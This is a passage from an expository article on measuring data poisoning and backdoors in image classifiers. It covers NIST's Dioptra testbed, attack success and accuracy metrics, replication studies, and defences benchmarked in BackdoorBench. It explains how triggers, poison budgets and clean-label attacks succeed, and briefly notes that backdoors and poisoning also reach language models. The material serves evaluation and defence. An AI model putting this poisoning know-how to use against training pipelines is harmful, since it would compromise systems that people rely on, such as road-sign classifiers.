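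Once the jobs finish, the tester can fetch the latest metrics for all of them with one request to the Python client. NIST notes that the client returns special values such as "NaN" (not a number) as text. A training run that goes badly wrong can produce a NaN, so a program that averages results over several seeds needs a rule for failed runs. Silently dropping them could bias the comparison, particularly if training fails more often at high poison budgets.

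### What the type check catches

Before a job runs, Dioptra checks that each value in the task graph has the right type for the task that receives it. The types work much as in programming languages. NIST's *Plugin Parameter Types* describes built-in types for text, whole numbers, other numbers and true-or-false values, as well as lists, mappings and types that the tester defines.

In the road-sign experiment, the check would catch a tester who passed the name of the image folder to `train_classifier` instead of the images themselves. NIST's *Entrypoints* gives a similar example of text passed to a task that requires a table of data. Python would normally raise such an error only when it reached the faulty step. If that step came at the end of a long training run, the tester could lose hours of computing time.

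The check also applies to saved artifacts, so a tester can't select a dataset for an input that requires a model, provided the two have different types.

The check can catch more mistakes if testers define their own types. In Dioptra, a simple type is only a name, and two simple types with different names are incompatible unless the tester has declared one a subtype of the other. The tester could therefore give the road-sign photographs two types, `training_images` and `test_images`, even though Python stores them in the same way. Dioptra would then reject a graph that trained on the test photographs, a mistake that can make a model look much better than it is.

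The check uses only the types the tester has declared, without running the functions or inspecting their outputs. If a function returns the accuracy first and the model second, but the tester has registered them in the opposite order, the graph can pass the check and fail later. An input of type "any" accepts everything, so a tester who uses "any" to save time loses most of the protection.

A value can pass Dioptra's type check and still be wrong. Dioptra treats whole numbers as a subtype of "number", so a tester who enters 10 instead of 0.10 for the poison share will get no warning. The functions have to reject such values themselves. The check also doesn't detect a sticker in the wrong place or a wrong target label. NIST acknowledges that passing it is "not sufficient for correctness".

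### What a snapshot preserves

If a tester changes the poisoning function partway through the work, the earlier results belong to the old version. Dioptra therefore creates snapshots of components automatically, according to NIST. NIST's *Source code for dioptra.client.jobs* shows that a program can request a job's metrics, snapshots, status, log, settings and input artifacts. Another tester can use these to see which version of the code ran and with which values.

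This would help with discrepancies like the one in SecML-Torch's tutorial, where the text and the code give different shares of poisoned data. If the share is a setting of the entrypoint, the record contains the value the job received, even if the tester's notes give a different one. But if the tester has written the number directly into the function, a reader has to find it in the saved code. Testers should therefore define anything they might want to report or change as a setting.

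Dioptra also links each artifact to the version of the code that saved it. NIST's *Artifacts* explains that later jobs load the artifact with that same version, so a change to the file format shouldn't make old models unreadable. A tester can also add a file without this link, but NIST notes that people can then only download it, not use it as input to another job.

These records let researchers trace a result back through several jobs. If a classifier has an unexpectedly high attack success rate, the test job identifies the saved model, the training job that produced the model identifies the poison share, and the snapshot shows how the code applied it. NIST's slides for a June 9, 2026 webinar, *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), describe this history as the basis for a detailed "bill of materials", a list of everything that went into a result.

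The list may still have gaps, because NIST's examples of components with snapshots include experiments, plugins, entrypoints and artifacts but not datasets or workers. If somebody replaces the photographs in the training folder, the old job's record may still show the same folder name even though the contents have changed. The tester can guard against this by saving the poisoned dataset as an artifact, or at least saving its checksum, a short code calculated from the files that changes if they do. The worker's PyTorch version is also worth recording, because a snapshot of a function that calls PyTorch doesn't necessarily preserve PyTorch itself.

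Rerunning an experiment from a complete record may still not produce exactly the same model. GPUs can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the small rounding differences this causes can grow during training. Another group can expect to reproduce the pattern of results over several seeds, but not the exact numbers from one run.

### Why the number of runs grows so quickly

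Imagine a larger study with five model architectures, three datasets, four attacks, four defences, five poison budgets and five seeds. The number of combinations is

5 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 6,000

If every defence changes the training procedure, every combination needs its own training run. At ten minutes each, 6,000 runs would take one machine 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and eight machines more than five days. A saved ResNet50, one of the architectures on NIST's slides, occupies about 100 megabytes, so 6,000 of them would fill roughly 600 gigabytes.

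The total doesn't include clean baselines. A defence can lower a model's accuracy even when there is no poison, so the tester needs an unpoisoned model for each architecture, dataset, defence and seed. This adds 300 training runs.

A study of evasion attacks with the same numbers of options, but five attack strengths instead of the five poison budgets, also has 6,000 combinations. But if the defences don't affect training, the tester needs to train only one model for each architecture, dataset and seed. That makes 75 models, which take 12.5 hours to train at ten minutes each. The tester still has to run all 6,000 tests, but testing a model is usually much quicker than training one.

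| Study design | Models to train |
|---|---|
| Poisoning, with defences that change training | 6,000 |
| Poisoning, with defences that act only on the finished model or its inputs | 1,500 |
| Poisoning, changing one factor at a time from a reference case | 85 |
| Evasion, with no defences that change training | 75 |

The smallest poisoning design in the table starts from one reference combination and changes the architecture, dataset, attack, defence or budget one at a time. This gives 17 combinations, each run with five seeds. This design misses interactions between factors. For example, a defence might work well at the reference budget of 1% but fail at 5% against one particular attack, and the tester would never run that combination. A sensible compromise is to start with this design and then test all combinations of the factors that seem to matter most.

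Dioptra makes a large study easier to organise, since a short Python program can submit a job for every combination and the queue can distribute the jobs among the workers. NIST presents the platform as an answer to the growing number of combinations, which is fair when it comes to managing the jobs. Testers still have to decide which combinations to leave out, and the study needs the same amount of computation except where they can reuse saved models and datasets.

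### What users have to bring

Dioptra mainly runs the tester's own code, which must be in Python. The tester has to supply a model, the data, functions for the attacks and defences, and enough computing power. For poisoning, the tester must also be able to train the model, so a finished copy or access through a website is not enough.

SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* suggested that the documentation and demonstrations could help people with little programming experience. That is plausible for changing the settings of an existing entrypoint in the web interface, but creating a new attack or working out why a job failed still takes a programmer.

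Installation has become simpler. The instructions for release 1.0.0 told users to build the Docker containers themselves, whereas those for the current release, 1.1.0, let them download ready-made ones, including optional GPU workers, according to NIST. (NIST's official record of the software also mentions a version 1.0.1, but this was only an update to the record's descriptive information.)

Dioptra requires users to log in but does little to restrict what they can see or change afterwards. All users currently belong to a single "public" group, and NIST's instructions for both releases describe access controls as "coming soon". This hardly matters to a small research team, but it is a bigger problem for a red-team exercise whose organisers may want to hide the trigger from participants. Until NIST adds finer controls, a separate installation for each group is probably safest.

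### Has anyone used Dioptra to measure poisoning?

Dioptra's design allows poisoning experiments, and NIST has had them in mind from the start. The webinar slides list "Poison Frogs", the clean-label attack by Shafahi and colleagues, among the components that testers can combine. It appears under "data augmentation", next to adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on attacked examples. The category makes sense because these methods all change the training data, but it may confuse readers who know data augmentation as a way to improve a model.

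The webinar's demonstration and motivating example were both about evasion attacks. The example showed how a patch or a faint disturbance changes a classifier's answer. The metrics on the slides were clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and "robustness radius". Attack success rate was not included, but the list was open-ended and a tester can log any number as a metric.

NIST is currently using the Dioptra platform for genomics. The team is training and testing Stratomod with it, a model that classifies errors in the detection of genetic variants, and is preparing a demonstration that tracks the history of data through a genomic analysis. Both projects use the platform's record-keeping, but neither measures the effect of poisoned data.

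No published study appears to report poisoning results obtained with Dioptra. Some organisations may have run such tests privately, since anyone can download the software and nobody has to report how they use it. For now, the case for Dioptra as a poisoning testbed rests on its design. As a useful first check, researchers could repeat a known attack, such as BadNets, and publish the results with the complete job records. Another group could then test whether the records alone are enough to reproduce the result, and how much work that takes.

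### Armory and the Defense Department's tools

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funded a similar testbed called Armory, which the company Two Six Technologies built for the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. In Armory's original version, the user writes a configuration file that names the dataset, model, attack, defence and metrics, and the software runs the evaluation in a Docker container. Many of its attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

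Armory includes ready-made scenarios, some of which poison road-sign classifiers. They make it quicker than Dioptra for running a standard poisoning test, because they already fix much of the procedure. Dioptra is more flexible, with a web interface and a shared database of jobs, but the tester has to assemble more of the experiment. GARD ended in 2024, and it's unclear how much maintenance Armory still receives.

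The department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) instead consists of separate Python libraries that follow common rules for representing models and datasets, so testers can combine them in their own programs. One, HEART, is IBM's extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and focuses on evasion attacks against image classifiers and object detectors. JATIC's developers were still releasing new versions of their public libraries in 2025.

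A tester could combine these tools, for instance by calling HEART's attacks from a Dioptra function task. Dioptra would manage the queue and keep the records. For poisoning, the tester could call the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox directly instead of using HEART.

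## How the damage is measured

Testers measure the damage from poisoning by comparing the poisoned model with a clean baseline that differs only in its training data.

### The basic measures

For a model f and a test set of N ordinary inputs, clean accuracy is

A(f) = (number of test inputs x with f(x) = y) / N

where y is the correct label of x. The accuracy drop compares the control, f₀, with the poisoned model, f₁:

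accuracy drop = A(f₀) − A(f₁)

This is the main measure for availability poisoning. For a backdoor, the tester also needs the attack success rate. The tester adds the trigger to n test inputs and counts how many of them the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, t:

S(f) = (number of inputs x with f(T(x)) = t) / n

Here T(x) is the input x with the trigger added.

Researchers differ on which test inputs to include. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) uses all those that don't already belong to class t. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, use only the class that their attacker wants the model to misread. Both leave out class t, which would inflate the score. In a test set with ten equally large classes, including it would give a model that ignores the trigger a score of about 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to class t.

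Because a targeted attack on a single photograph gives only one result, researchers repeat the whole attack with different photographs and report the share of attempts that succeed. A success rate of 87% then means that 87 of 100 attacks worked, whereas for a backdoor it usually means that one model misclassified 870 of 1,000 images containing the trigger.

The control also makes mistakes, and some of them happen to be the ones the attacker wants. Dey and Islam measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Models trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. An attack success rate of 7% would therefore be a small effect for trucks and practically no effect for dogs. Subtracting the control's rate gives the part that the poison explains:

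excess success = S(f₁) − S(f₀)

The control, a clean model, has to be tested on the same triggered inputs as the poisoned model. If a sticker hides half of a stop sign, the clean model may misclassify the sign too, and the attacker wouldn't need to poison anything.

If an attacker controls m of the M examples in a training set, the poison budget can be given as the count m or the fraction m/M.

### Why a backdoored model can pass an accuracy test

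An accuracy test reveals a backdoor only to the extent that the test images contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a yellow sticker on a stop sign, 10 of 10,000 test photographs show such signs, and the model misreads 87% of them. The backdoor then adds about eight errors, which lowers the model's accuracy by 0.08 percentage points.

Training on poisoned data can make a model slightly less accurate on ordinary images, but the loss is often too small to notice. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10. Without poison, it classified 94.7% of the test images correctly. With a BadNets patch on 5% of the training images, accuracy was 94.5% and the attack success rate was 100%. With the patch on only 0.3% of the training images, the success rate was still 100% and accuracy was the same as without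 poison.

A model's accuracy on clean images doesn't show whether an attack has worked. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) tried four triggers on a network called NasNet. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 92% or 93% with every trigger, while the attack success rate ranged from 6% to 74%.

Some backdoors reduce a model's accuracy on clean data. Dey and Islam tested FLIP, an attack that changes labels and leaves the images alone. Changing 3% of the labels gave the attack a success rate of 99.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.6% to 89.5%. Testers can measure this drop because they poisoned the data themselves and kept the original. A developer who unknowingly trains on such data sees only the 89.5% and has no model trained on clean data to compare it with.

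Dey and Islam also repeated FLIP with a different trigger, a small patch. Their clean accuracy was almost identical to the published figure (89.94% against 89.91%), but their attack success rate was 32.4% instead of 99.9%. They had put the patch in one corner of the image, whereas the published result used all four. Comparing only clean accuracy would have made the replication look successful.

### A worked example

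The numbers in this example are invented. A tester measures the yellow-sticker backdoor on 10,000 test photographs of road signs, 1,000 of which show stop signs.

| | Control | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs | 12 of 1,000 | 870 of 1,000 |

The accuracy drop is 0.5 points, or 50 more errors in 10,000 photographs. The excess success is

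0.870 − 0.012 = 0.858

or 85.8 percentage points.

A different set of 1,000 stop signs would give slightly different numbers. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. For a share p measured on n independent photographs, it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

This gives standard errors of 1.06 points for the poisoned model and 0.34 for the control. The standard error of the difference is √(1.06² + 0.34²), or 1.12 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the interval for the excess success runs from roughly 83.6 to 88.0 points.

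The calculation treats the two models' answers as independent, although both models were tested on the same photographs. This makes little difference here. The correct standard error is between 1.10 and 1.21 points, depending on how many of the control's 12 misread signs the poisoned model also misreads.

It matters more for the accuracy drop. If the tester treats the answers as independent, the interval runs from −0.2 to 1.2 points and includes zero. But suppose the tester has saved every answer, and finds that only the control was right on 200 photographs and only the poisoned model on 150. The standard error of the drop is then

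√( 200 + 150 − 50²/10,000 ) / 10,000

which is 0.19 points, and the interval is 0.1 to 0.9. Testers should therefore save the individual answers as well as the totals.

### Variation between training runs

These intervals show how much the results for these two particular models depend on the choice of test photographs, but not how much the results would change if the tester retrained both models. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) treats the sampling of test data and the randomness of training as separate sources of error, and a study of poisoning needs to include both.

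The half-point drop in the example could easily come from random variation between training runs. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports training the same network on CIFAR-10 with 500 different seeds. Without any poisoning, accuracies around 90.5% were as common as accuracies around 91.0%.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports pairs of random seeds that produced models more than a percentage point apart in accuracy, but argues that hardly any of this gap reflects a real difference in quality. On this view, a "lucky" seed produces a model that happens to suit one test set and would have no advantage on new images. A tester who compares one poisoned model with one control on a single test set can therefore mistake a chance difference between seeds for damage from the poison.

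Attack success can vary much more than accuracy. In one of Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 71% ± 2 points, while attack success was 58% ± 18 points. The larger spread probably reflects differences between the attacked classes as well as chance.

Suppose the tester in the example trains five poisoned models and five controls:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
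|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, poisoned model (%) | 87.0 | 91.5 | 78.2 | 94.1 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| Same error, control (%) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The poisoned models' rates have a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 2.8 for their mean, and the controls add almost nothing. The tester then adds the uncertainty from the choice of photographs:

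√( 2.8² + 1.1² ) ≈ 3.0 points

This is slightly cautious because the differences between runs already include a little of the chance variation from the photographs. With only five runs, the standard deviation is uncertain, so the 95% interval must extend more than 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The excess success is now 85.7 points, with an interval of roughly 78 to 94, more than three times as wide as the interval from a single pair of models.

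Testing ten times as many stop signs would reduce the standard error only from 3.0 to 2.8, while training 20 models of each kind would reduce it to 1.8. Photographs are usually cheaper than training runs, so testers may be tempted to collect more photographs even when training more models would reduce the error further.

The repeated runs should vary everything that chance would vary in a real attack. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which concerns small add-ons to language models, each seed determines which examples are poisoned, the initial parameters and the order of the training data. Varying only the initial parameters would not show whether some selections of images make better poison than others.

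Testers also need to score an attack on different runs from the ones they used to choose its settings. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, used one range of seeds to tune their CIFAR-10 attack and another to evaluate it. They usually evaluated ten random combinations of classes and images, retrained the model several times for each, and reported the mean and standard error.

### What happened when one group retested four attacks

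Schwarzschild and colleagues found in 2021 that some early papers on poisoning had used a single set of initial parameters for every experiment, or a single target image. They therefore rebuilt four published attacks in one framework and ran 100 trials for most results. In each trial, they randomly picked one of ten pre-trained models, a target image, and the images to poison.

Two of the attacks, feature collision (the "Poison Frogs" method) and convex polytope, are triggerless. Convex polytope surrounds the target with several poison images, so that the target's features are a mixture of theirs. The other two attacks plant backdoors. The clean-label backdoor distorts correctly labelled images and adds a patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses poison images that have no visible patch but whose features resemble those of patched images.

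Schwarzschild and colleagues first followed each original paper as closely as they could, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Normalisation, augmentation and SGD | 51 | 12 or 19 | 1 | 11 |
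| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Victim pre-trained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Attacker doesn't know the architecture | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

Three routine training practices together reduced feature collision from 92% to 51% and nearly eliminated the clean-label backdoor: data augmentation (randomly flipping and cropping the training images), normalisation (rescaling their pixel values) and SGD (stochastic gradient descent, a standard training algorithm). The hidden-trigger backdoor fell to 18% against a ResNet-18, a much more common network than the one in the original paper.

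The paper gives two success rates for convex polytope with augmentation, 19.09% in the main text and 12.00% in the appendix. The appendix figure is consistent with 100 trials, but 19.09% is not, though it could come from 21 successes in 110. Both are large drops from 88%.

It's also hard to say how much of the fall comes from augmentation. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison than models trained with Adam, another common algorithm. That holds for the convex polytope attack, which succeeded in 37% of trials with Adam, normalisation and augmentation. But feature collision did slightly better with SGD (51%) than with Adam (42%), a difference small enough to be chance.

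The original feature-collision baseline also used a weak network, which classified only 74% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas a ResNet-18 with normalisation and augmentation reached 95%. A developer would have little reason to use the weaker model, so we can learn little from its vulnerability about models that people would deploy.

The ± values in the paper appear to be single standard errors. Feature collision's baseline, for example, is 92.00 ± 2.71, and 2.71 matches the binomial standard error, √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100). A 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 87% to 97%, so the gap between feature collision's 92% and the other triggerless attack's 88% could be due to chance. Chance could also explain the hidden-trigger backdoor's fall from 69% to 59% under the stricter pixel limit, but not its fall to 18% on ResNet-18.

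When an attack had fewer than five successes or failures, Schwarzschild and colleagues calculated the standard error as if the success rate were 50%. This is why the appendix lists feature collision's success rate on ResNet-18 as 4.00 ± 5.00%. An exact 95% interval for 4 successes in 100 trials runs from about 1% to 10%.

Small changes at test time also affected success rates. Flipping the target photograph horizontally reduced the success rate of feature collision to 7% and that of convex polytope to 40%. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded in 20% of trials with a patch 3 pixels wide and in 69% with one 8 pixels wide. A comparison of two backdoors with different patch sizes could therefore easily favor the one with the larger patch.

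Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested all the attacks under common rules, with 500 poison images, the strict pixel limit and training from scratch on CIFAR-10. On average over three architectures, the four attacks succeeded in 1% to 3% of trials. Witches' Brew, a newer method that adjusts the poison so that training on it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, succeeded in 26% on average, ranging from 8% on one architecture to 45% on another.

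Averages can also hide differences between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found that some images are harder to poison than others, and that this difference matters most when little of the data is poisoned. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks were generally easy.

The low success rates from 2021 are out of date and don't set a limit on what clean-label attacks can do. Tajalli and colleagues report that Narcissus, a later clean-label backdoor, succeeded on 98.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with 0.3% of the training data poisoned, or 150 images. The conditions differed, however, because the trigger shown to the finished model could be more visible than the changes to the training images.

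### Share and count

A share of 1% is 5 images in a dataset of 500 and 500 images in a dataset of 50,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether these budgets are equivalent by keeping the share at 1% while enlarging the dataset. The success rates are again in percent.

| Training images | Poison images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
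| 500 | 5 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76 | 76 | 4 | 56 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

The poisoned share alone doesn't determine an attack's success. With the share held fixed, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%, almost entirely after 200 poison images. The ± values imply about 50 trials per figure for every attack except the hidden-trigger backdoor, but these changes are too large to be chance. A paper that reports only "1% poisoned" therefore leaves out important information, including the number of poison images.

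The number of poison examples can be more informative than their share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models that learn from images and their captions. A backdoor with 300 poison images worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million examples, although the share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. But the count alone didn't determine how well an attack worked, because one with 75 poison images became weaker at 2 to 3 million examples. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also found that the count mattered more than the share.

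Carlini and Terzis's targeted attacks used far less poison. Three poison images among 3 million examples made the model misclassify a chosen photograph about 40% of the time, and the same share of poison in a larger dataset, 15 images among 15 million, did so about 20% of the time. The difference could be due to chance rather than dataset size, because each rate comes from 32 trained models, which gives the difference a standard error of about 11 points. Even 32 models can take a lot of compute to train. The backdoor experiments trained that many at each of three budgets and took about 10,000 hours of GPU time.

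Researchers can also calculate the poisoned share from different totals. Truong and colleagues define the "poison-rate" as the share of one class that the attacker replaces. On their flower dataset, a rate of 10% meant that about 2% of all training images were poisoned. The gap grows with the number of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that poisoning 10% of one class in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes affects 0.01% of the images.

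The number of poisoned images is easier to relate to what an attacker can do. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the most common website supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled one such site could plant a handful of images per class, unless the developer collected many more from it.

Poisoning more of the data doesn't always help the attacker. Adap-Patch is a backdoor attack designed to make poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones. In Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it succeeded on 92.2% of triggered images when 0.3% of the data was poisoned, but on only 30.1% when 5% was poisoned. Testers who try only a high poisoning rate can therefore miss an attack that works at a lower one.

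### Three simple classifiers in 2026

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared label flipping with a backdoor on three older kinds of classifier. Logistic regression and a linear SVM give every pixel a weight for each class and add up the weighted pixel values. The third, a random forest, combined the votes of 100 decision trees. The datasets were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing instead of digits.

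For each dataset, Khan and Abusaqer used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images (400, 800 or 1,600). For label flipping, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they added a white square three pixels wide to the bottom right corner of each poisoned image and changed its label to class 0. They then put the same square on all test images from the other nine classes and counted how many the model assigned to class 0.

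The table shows the results with 20% of the data poisoned. Accuracy drops are in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy of control | Drop from label flipping | Drop from backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% |
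| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% |

Label flipping noticeably harmed the two linear models, while the backdoor did much less damage to clean accuracy. The backdoor's success rate was between 96.67% and 100% across all three poisoning budgets. With 5% of the MNIST data poisoned, the clean accuracy of logistic regression and the random forest rose by 0.05 points, or one test image.

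The random forest had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets, and label flipping reduced it only slightly, but its backdoor success rate was always at least 99%. A model that tolerates random label errors can still learn a consistent false rule. This rule was also easy to learn because the corner where the white square appears is normally black in MNIST, so a linear model can give those pixels weights that affect its prediction only when the square is present.

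Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed seed and report no repeated runs, so the small differences in their results mean little. For example, the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST lost 6.6 points of accuracy with 10% of the labels flipped and 6.0 points with 20%, a difference of 12 test images that is probably noise. They also don't report how often the control assigned images with the white square to class 0. A clean model with an accuracy of 77% or more is very unlikely to make that mistake often enough to explain a rate of 97%, but the missing figure would matter for a weaker attack.

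The tests used too many poisoned images to show how many the backdoor needs. The backdoor was already close to its maximum effect with 400, and might have worked with 40. A useful follow-up would reduce the number until the attack fails, with several training runs at each step.

### From test results to deployed systems

Khan and Abusaqer's models have little in common with modern vision systems, but they support the conclusion that high clean accuracy is not evidence that any given classifier has no backdoor. One counterexample is enough to establish this, and Tajalli and colleagues provide more counterexamples using modern networks.

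Neither their success rates nor Schwarzschild and colleagues' can tell us how likely a deployed system is to be compromised. Both groups poisoned the data themselves, so a success rate of 97% describes what happens once an attacker has already got the poison in. For a backdoor in a road-sign classifier, the probability of harm is roughly

P(poison enters the data) × P(backdoor forms) × P(trigger appears) × P(model misreads the sign)

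where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Most of the experiments in this section measure only the second and fourth factors. The first depends on how the developer collects and checks data, and the third on whether the attacker can reach the signs.

The measured rates may not carry over to other systems. Khan and Abusaqer gave the attacker control over the labels and at least 5% of the data, put the trigger in the same place in training and testing, and had nobody inspect the images. A real attacker would probably have a harder time. Schwarzschild and colleagues' low figures could understate the damage, because they ran existing attacks in conditions those attacks weren't designed for. An attacker who expects a developer to use augmentation can account for it when making the poison.

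An attack with a low success rate can still pose a risk. If a targeted attack works in 4% of attempts, an attacker who can poison 50 independently trained models should expect it to work in about two of them. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the models do. To find the rate for a particular system, a developer has to measure it with that system's architecture, training procedure and data.

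## How defences and detectors are tested

Testers measure a defence by running the same poisoning experiment with and without it and comparing the results. A detector checks whether a dataset or a finished model is poisoned. To test a model detector, testers collect poisoned and clean models and measure how well the detector tells them apart.

### Where a defence can act

A developer can filter the data before training, change the training procedure, or repair or inspect the finished model.

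Filters flag training examples that don't fit with others of the same label. In activation clustering, the developer trains a model on the suspect data and records the model's features for every image. If somebody has put yellow stickers on stop signs and relabelled them "speed limit", these images often form a separate group among the speed-limit signs, because the model classifies them by the sticker. The developer discards the smaller group and trains a new model on the rest.

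Anti-backdoor learning changes the training procedure. Networks often fit images with a simple trigger faster than ordinary images, so the developer sets aside the images whose loss falls unusually quickly and later trains the model to unlearn them.

Other methods need only the finished model and usually a few clean images. In fine-pruning, the developer removes neurons that hardly respond to clean images, since the backdoor may depend on those neurons, and then briefly retrains the model. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch may be a trigger.

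A developer who scraped the training data from the web can use all of these methods, but a buyer who receives only a finished model can't filter the data it was trained on.

### What the scores measure

To test a filter, the tester counts how many poisoned examples it removes and how many clean ones it discards. Suppose 100 of 10,000 road-sign photographs are poisoned, and a filter removes 90 of these along with 495 clean ones, or 5% of the clean data. The ten poisoned photographs that remain might still be enough to plant a backdoor, so the tester also has to train a model on the filtered data and measure the attack success rate.

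For a repair, the tester measures how much attack success it removes and how much clean accuracy it costs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, combine the two in a "defence effectiveness rate". With S for attack success and A for clean accuracy, it is

DER = [ max(0, S_before − S_after) − max(0, A_before − A_after) + 1 ] / 2

TrojAI, a US intelligence programme on backdoors, used a different measure called fidelity. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) define it in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, as

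fidelity = (S_before − S_after) / S_before × A_after / A_before

The following table uses the invented road-sign model from the previous section, which had an attack success rate of 87% and a clean accuracy of 93.5%.

| Repair | Attack success after | Clean accuracy after | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 93.5% | 0.50 | 0 |
| A good repair | 5% | 91.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| A ruined model that answers "give way" to everything | 0% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.05 |

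A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, and one that destroys the model scores almost the same, so a DER of 0.5 doesn't mean that a defence is half successful.

Neither measure shows whether the repaired model gives the right answer when the trigger is present. If the model classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a give-way sign, the attack has failed, but the car still won't stop. Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their correct class. In their tests, the shortfall in robust accuracy was larger on datasets with more classes, presumably because there are more possible wrong answers.

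The accuracy a clean model loses when repaired also matters, because a buyer may repair a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

### What BackdoorBench found

BackdoorBench is a benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences with the same code. The first edition had 8 attacks and 9 defences, and the extended 2024 edition has 20 attacks and 32 defences.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences. They used four image datasets, four architectures and five poison budgets, from 0.1% to 10% of the training data. Testing every combination would take 15,360 evaluations, but they report 11,492, possibly because some defences work only with certain architectures.

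Most defences could remove a BadNets backdoor. On all four datasets, they did much worse against Blended, a 2017 attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Most defences also scored far lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets. A defence tested only on CIFAR-10 may therefore perform worse on a more realistic task.

The effect of the poison budget depended on the defence. The next table summarises results for CIFAR-10 and a version of ResNet-18.

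| Defences | Method | Attack success as the poison budget rises |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures, D-BR, D-ST, DBD | Find poisoned examples and remove or isolate them | Usually rises |
| CLP | Removes neurons with suspicious weights, without using any data | Usually rises |
| Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse | Retrain the model on a small clean dataset | Rises at first, then falls sharply |
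| ANP, I-BAU | Look for the model's most sensitive neurons or inputs, then prune or retrain | Stays low, except for a few attacks |

The fall in the third row is surprising, since one would expect more poison to make a backdoor harder to remove. Wu and colleagues looked at one clean-label attack to find out why. With 5% poison, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean retraining images correctly before retraining, so retraining hardly changed the network. With 10% poison, it classified only 92% correctly, so retraining changed the network much more, which also disrupted the backdoor.

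Testers therefore need to try these defences at lower budgets too.

When Wu and colleagues varied the method of choosing which images to poison, attack success changed noticeably at a budget of 1% but much less at 10%. Small differences between two defences at low budgets may therefore be due to luck in which images were poisoned.

### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in a benchmark are fixed before the test starts, and most of their inventors had no particular defence in mind. But real attackers can download a published defence and practise against it. Wu and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which researchers soon find ways around each new defence.

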